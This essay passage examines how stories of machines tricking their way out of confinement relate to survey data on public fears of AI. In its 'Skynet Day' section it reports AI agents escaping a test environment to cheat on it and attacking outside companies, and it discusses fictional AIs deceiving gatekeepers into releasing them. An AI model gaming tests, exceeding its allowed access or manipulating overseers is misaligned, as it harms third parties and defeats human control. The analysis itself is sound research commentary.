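*Ex Machina* would be harder to test because viewers disagree about whether Ava is the villain. Viewers who see her as a scheming machine might become warier of AI, while those who see her as a prisoner might feel more sympathy for it. The average attitude could then stay the same even though the film had changed both groups' minds.

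## Which intuitions about AI risk the stories express

The popularity of stories in which machines trick their way out of confinement doesn't show that the public expects real machines to try it. People also pay to watch films about vampires without believing in them. A plot can last because audiences find it plausible, because they enjoy it, or because studios repeat what made money before, and ticket sales don't show which of these reasons applies.

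Other evidence might:

- If audiences believe the plot, the belief should also turn up in surveys that don't mention films.
- If they only enjoy it, the plot should work just as well with a captive nobody believes in.
- If studios are repeating themselves, the plot should cluster in sequels and imitations, and writers should remember commercial reasons for using it.

The Grimms' tale of the spirit in the bottle suggests that the plot is popular partly because people enjoy it, since the tale entertained readers before computers existed. There is also some evidence that storytellers are repeating earlier stories. *Terminator 3* and *Terminator Genisys* belong to one franchise, and John Brancato's account of writing *Terminator 3* is mostly about what its producers and director would accept. Neither point rules out that people also believe the risk is real, since a plot can be popular for several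 reasons.

Knowing that a person has seen a film about AI reveals almost nothing about what they think, because most people have seen one. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of people had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 internet users in eight countries in July 2019, and 40% said they had learned about AI from films or television shows. So if a poll finds that the public shares a belief with the films, people may have learned that belief from the films. Mentioning a film doesn't necessarily express fear. When someone answered a question about their feelings with "Skynet" or "Terminator", the researchers classed the answer as "futuristic", which could be positive or negative, rather than "worrying".

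### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), looked for the beliefs behind AI stories in 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a fear attached:

- People hope for *immortality*, or much longer lives, and fear *inhumanity*, the loss of their identity as they become more like machines.
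- They hope for *ease*, a life free of work, and fear *obsolescence*, in which nobody needs them.
- They hope for *gratification*, in which AI fulfils their desires, and fear *alienation*, in which people no longer need each other.
- They hope for *dominance*, or power over others, and fear an *uprising*, in which that power turns on them.

Control connects the hope and the fear in each pair. A weapon gives its owner dominance while it obeys him and threatens him once it stops. Cave and Dihal think the hopes are unstable because whatever would fulfil one also makes the matching fear possible.

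Stories about deceptive release combine the hope of dominance with the fear of uprising. General Brewster connects Skynet to gain power over an enemy, and Skynet uses that power against his own side. He doesn't expect this because he still believes he will be in control. The audience already suspects that he won't, so the act that fulfils his hope also fulfils their fear.

Some of the other stories fit this pair less well. Caleb wants love from Ava, which is a form of gratification, but he ends up a prisoner, not just alienated from other people. In *Upgrade*, Grey wants a working body and loses himself to the chip in his spine, so immortality and inhumanity describe his case at least as well. An AI can apparently use any of the four hopes to trick someone into releasing it, as long as that person wants the thing badly enough.

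### What the British public thought in "Scary Robots"

The scheme describes stories, so Cave, Coughlan and Dihal ran a survey for *Scary Robots* (2019) to find out whether the public shared these hopes and fears. They showed an online panel of 1,078 people one sentence for each hope and fear, and weighted the answers to represent the UK. Respondents rated their feelings from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The table counts scores of 1 to 3 as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited. It also counts likelihood ratings of 8 or more as "likely".

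| Hope or fear | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

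Uprising was the third best known. 16% of people thought it unlikely, and nearly twice as many thought it likely. Dominance worried twice as many people as it excited, although Cave and colleagues had classed it as a hope. They suggest that people may not identify with "their" military, or may object to machines that choose whom to kill.

The survey's wording makes the uprising figures hard to interpret. Respondents read that "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which doesn't mention a revolt. Someone could agree because computers already beat people at chess. The 30% who thought this likely may include many people who had never worried about an AI uprising.

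The survey contains little direct evidence that films were responsible. More men (48%) than women (39%) had heard of the uprising idea, and Cave and colleagues suggest this is because science fiction has mostly aimed at male audiences. But when people described AI in their own words, about a quarter mentioned robots, while only 14 people mentioned fiction and two of those named *The Terminator*.

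Polls suggest that worry about AI has grown since then. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 (when the wording was slightly different), 38% in December 2022 and 52% by August 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% through the latest survey, conducted June 22–28, 2026.

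Nearly all of this rise came in the months after ChatGPT's release. Films had shown killer machines for decades by then, so real AI and the news about it are a more likely cause than films. The Pew figures aren't directly comparable with those in "Scary Robots", which used a different question in a different country.

Other polls also show more worry than enthusiasm about AI. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely American voters on June 10–11, 56% were more concerned than excited about AI and 18% were more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and older. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults between March 31 and April 2 how they felt about advances in AI and let them choose multiple words. 54% chose "cautious" and 47% chose "concerned".

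General worry doesn't reveal which intuitions lie behind it, though. Stories of deceptive release suggest at least four:

- A dangerous AI must want something, as a person does.
- People are the weak point in any safeguard.
- Developers and officials will release AI too soon under pressure.
- Nobody can recall an AI after its release.

### Whether a dangerous AI must want something

The machines in these stories nearly always want something a viewer can understand. Ava wants to leave her room, and STEM wants a body. If audiences share the intuition that a dangerous AI has desires like these, they would probably find it hard to imagine one without a mind of its own.

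A German survey suggests that many people can imagine an AI like those in the stories. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 things AI might do within ten years. The table gives their average expectations on a scale from −100 (it will not happen) to +100 (it will).

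| In ten years, AI … | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +67.7 | +90.5 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18.1 | −24.2 |
| has its own consciousness | −10.7 | −51.7 |
| considers humans as a threat | −11.6 | −46.7 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 |

On average, the public leaned towards expecting people to lose control of AI, but against expecting AI to be conscious or to see people as a threat. They were far more confident that criminals would misuse AI, a scenario in which the dangerous desires are human. Only self-driving cars received a higher score.

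However, averages can hide disagreement among the public. Each person rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so some who expected a loss of control may also have expected hostility but not been asked about it. The expert figures are rough because only about 25 experts on average rated each statement. Being conscious is also different from wanting something.

In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (July 2026), 69.5% of Americans said that using AI in science and technology would "have unintended outcomes that are harmful". That could describe harm from accident or indifference as well as harm from a scheming machine, since its developers wouldn't have intended the scheming either.

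An American poll also suggests that people don't always imagine a superior mind. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults between October 23 and 27. According to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", and 61% that AI "will never surpass human intelligence". Those figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% of respondents must have called both statements likely.

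These people may think AI could destroy humanity without outsmarting it, for example in the hands of a careless government. Some of them may also have agreed with whatever the poll suggested. "Somewhat likely" is an easy answer to give, and Android Central's headline, that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day, makes their answers sound more definite than they were.

None of these polls included a question on whether an AI must want something in order to be dangerous. A pollster could ask whether an AI with no feelings or wishes could cause a catastrophe, ask the same about an AI that resents its makers, and compare the answers.

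### Whether people are the weak point

In these stories, the containment works, but the AI escapes by deceiving the person who can release it. Polls suggest that the public mostly sees people as the safeguard against AI rather than the weak point.

In a Quinnipiac University (2026) poll dated March 30, 81% of Americans surveyed said they would rely on a combination of AI and a human to read a medical scan, while 14% chose a human alone and 3% chose AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, thought it telling that most people would want the human there even if the AI were proven more accurate. A researcher quoted in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), on an August survey, says that people are fairly comfortable with a role for AI, "just not letting it make the final call".

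This preference makes sense if the worry is that the machine will make a mistake. A doctor who looks at the same scan has independent evidence and may notice an error. The doctor's review is less reassuring if the machine is trying to mislead the doctor. In *Ex Machina*, Caleb makes the final decision, and Ava escapes by influencing him.

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that Americans feel strongly that it is important to be able to tell AI-made pictures, videos and text from human ones, but that many don't trust their own ability to do it. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments were bad at noticing false claims, which suggests that this doubt is justified.

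Recognising a fake picture is very different from resisting an AI that is trying to get free. People who doubt their own judgement may also trust a trained professional's. No poll cited here covers whether an AI could trick the engineer or official in charge of it, so there is no good measure of how many people think gatekeepers are as easy to fool as the ones in the films.

### Whether developers and officials will release too soon

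Polls provide much more information about release, but most of their questions are about what companies and governments should do rather than what people expect them to do.

Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. They supported mandatory safety testing before release by 71% to 13%. 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8% disagreed.

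These are large majorities, but their size depends on the question. Across eight questions about federal oversight in the same survey, support ranged from 59% to 78%. A clearer example is a ban on local data centres, which 57% supported when the alternative was data centres without any AI-specific rules, and 38% supported when the alternative came with safety rules. The respondents also came from opt-in online panels and may differ from other voters in ways that weighting doesn't correct.

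Many people already wanted caution in 2019, when 82% of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said it was very or extremely important for large technology companies to weigh the pros and cons carefully before releasing new technologies. One Australian was angry that nobody ever considers negative effects "before technology is developed".

Discontent with the people in charge is the nearest thing to an expectation that they will fail:

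- Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 American adults between February 17 and March 20, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.
- In an Economist poll of February 13–16, YouGov (2026) found that a majority thought companies were investing too much in AI.
- The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, conducted 2,000 interviews with Americans between September 29 and October 5. It concluded that people saw AI's promise but were wary of unchecked progress towards systems that rival top human experts.

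Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected spoken answers from 1,087 adults between March 23 and April 3. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation. Someone who thinks the government has done too little might well expect a premature release, but they might also be thinking of lost jobs or fake videos. A few people remarked, without a prompt, that even the builders of AI don't seem to feel in control.

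The polls and the films differ most clearly over whom to trust. AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, but in *Terminator 3* the government is at fault. A voter who wanted officials to approve each release would be giving the job to people like Brewster. The two views can be consistent, because a civilian regulator with months to run tests would be in a much better position than a general in the middle of a cyberattack.

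None of these polls includes an emergency scenario. People might demand strict review on an ordinary day but abandon it if they thought an AI could stop an attack. A pollster could test this by giving a random half of the sample a version of the question in which the country's computers are failing.

### Whether anyone could recall a released AI

The most popular proposal in the AI Policy Institute's survey was a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, with 86% in favour and 6% against. Support was 88% among Democrats, 83% among Republicans and 74% among voters under 35.

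Wanting an off switch for AI doesn't necessarily mean fearing an AI that nobody can switch off. Some people might want a switch because they believe it would work, just as they want brakes on a car, while others might want one because they suspect that no such switch exists. Both groups would give the same answer to the AI Policy Institute's question, which didn't specify how the switch would operate.

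The Yahoo/YouGov poll comes closer, because it deals with what will happen. 63% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become so advanced that "humans won't be able to control it anymore". But the statement doesn't mention release, and losing control isn't always permanent. People lost control of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and regained it within days.

One respondent in "Scary Robots", asked why they felt unable to influence AI's development, wrote "that shit's out of the bottle now", which sounds like the old tales. Cave and colleagues treat this as technological determinism, the belief that a technology will develop whatever anyone does. This differs from the idea in the films, because a person can think that nobody will ever stop AI research and still expect a company to withdraw a faulty product.

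About 62% of survey respondents felt they couldn't influence how AI develops. Some blamed their age or lack of expertise, and others blamed companies and politicians for never consulting them. Ordinary people in these stories also have no say in the AI's release, though they suffer the consequences. This powerlessness may matter as much to the plot's appeal as anything the machine does, but the survey included no questions about films, so it can't show a connection.

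None of the polls here included a question about whether a company could shut down every copy of a dangerous AI after releasing it. Pollsters asking this would need to distinguish a model that runs only on the company's own computers from one that anybody can download.

Even people who think loss of control is likely may worry more about other risks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* reports that voters, when asked to choose the greater worry, leaned towards AI disrupting the economy over AI falling out of human control.

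### "Skynet Day"

On July 22, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, which gave people a real break-in to compare with the films. Some people began calling the date "Skynet Day". An Associated Press article carried by WTOP (2026) calls the name "the new shorthand" for the date, while Hindustan Times' *Not Skynet — yet* attributes it only to some people in the AI safety community. The narrower claim is safer because neither article shows how widely the name spread.

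The comparison was partly right, because a system did leave the place where its makers had confined it and act in ways they hadn't expected. The Associated Press takes the question behind decades of science fiction to be "What if it breaks out?" The people in charge were also slow to notice, as they are in *Terminator 3*. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who studies catastrophic risks, said of OpenAI and Anthropic, "It seems like they weren't even looking."

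The Associated Press says that Skynet "is not at hand". The Skynet of the films is self-aware, regards humanity as a threat and controls nuclear missiles, while OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test. The agents also weren't subtle. Hugging Face's systems recorded more than 17,000 of their actions and queries, and Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos said his team's own tests suggested that AI is "very noisy as an adversary".

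The article retells Skynet's rise from *Terminator 2*, in which no one tricks anyone into switching Skynet on. It also recalls the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park*, which are a better match for what happened because they are clever captives that work out on their own how to open a door, and they have no plan to exterminate humanity.

The name "Skynet" becomes less useful as people apply it to other cases. According to Hindustan Times, many now use it whenever an AI does something its creators didn't intend. But the Anthropic and Meta incidents happened because badly configured tests left the models connected to the internet. Irregular, the testing partner responsible, rejected the description "sandbox escape". In one of these cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company after deciding that the company must be part of the simulation. WOPR makes a similar mistake in *WarGames*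 when it can't tell a simulation from a war, so a tester who had that film in mind would check the network connection before looking for signs of rebellion.

Experts disagreed about how alarming the incidents were. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, called OpenAI's case a "warning shot". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, thought it was closer to the usual contest between attackers and defenders, because the abilities that let a model attack a system also let it defend one. The two could still agree on the facts, since Soares is mainly concerned with what later systems might do.

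It is too early to say whether "Skynet Day" changed public opinion. Rutgers reports that the share of Americans who say AI makes them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, but other news from the nearly two years between those surveys could also explain the rise. Pew's latest figures date from a month before the disclosure. A jump from the steady 50–52% when Pew next asks its question would be better evidence.

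### Whether Terminator comparisons mislead

People argued about such comparisons long before "Skynet Day". In 2023 the cryptographer Matthew Green complained that the AI safety community seemed to consist of people with fixable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". He asked whether anyone's vision went further than this.

In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner (2023), who writes about international relations and popular culture, argues that people understand a new problem through whatever examples come easily to mind. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. There are very few historical examples of a technology that threatened to end the world, so people borrow from fiction. Experts do this too. Ian Hogarth, an investor who warned in the *Financial Times* about "God-like AI", compared AI development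 with risky virus research but also mentioned *Jurassic Park*. Drezner was surprised only that *Terminator* comparisons weren't more common.

This explains well why people make the comparison, but it doesn't show that the comparison leads them to the right conclusion. The availability heuristic is a well-known source of error, because it can make a vivid event seem more likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning about generalising from fictional evidence describes much the same problem. Drezner's argument has also become weaker since he made it, because people can now cite a real example of an AI escaping its test environment.

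Cave and colleagues share Walton's worry that familiar images of AI distract people from present harms. Someone who pictures AI as a robot may fear "gun-toting killer robots" and pay less attention to biased algorithms. Someone waiting for a machine to become conscious could also overlook one that causes harm without being conscious.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have had to decide whether the familiarity of science fiction is worth the distortion. Carpenter (2016), in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, interviewed leading advocates and observed campaign events because scholars often claimed that science fiction influences global policy but rarely examined this in practice. Drezner cites Carpenter and Kevin Young's idea that fictional images prime an audience to see events in a certain way, but Carpenter and Young's own survey experiment found no significant effect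 of reminders of science fiction on the public as a whole. If that result holds more generally, a *Terminator* reference does less harm than Green feared and less good than a campaigner might hope.

A reference to a film is more useful when the speaker explains which part of the film is relevant. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the American military, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum", by which he meant that machines might be able to make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on the rules. Someone who has never seen the film can understand that concern and argue with it.

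Other uses of these stories are less helpful. The Associated Press quotes a Reddit user who wrote that Skynet had arrived under the pleasant name of Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. Lavender hasn't escaped its operators' control. The Israeli military says its analysts examine each target independently, and checking that claim requires knowing how long they spend on each name and how often they overrule the system.
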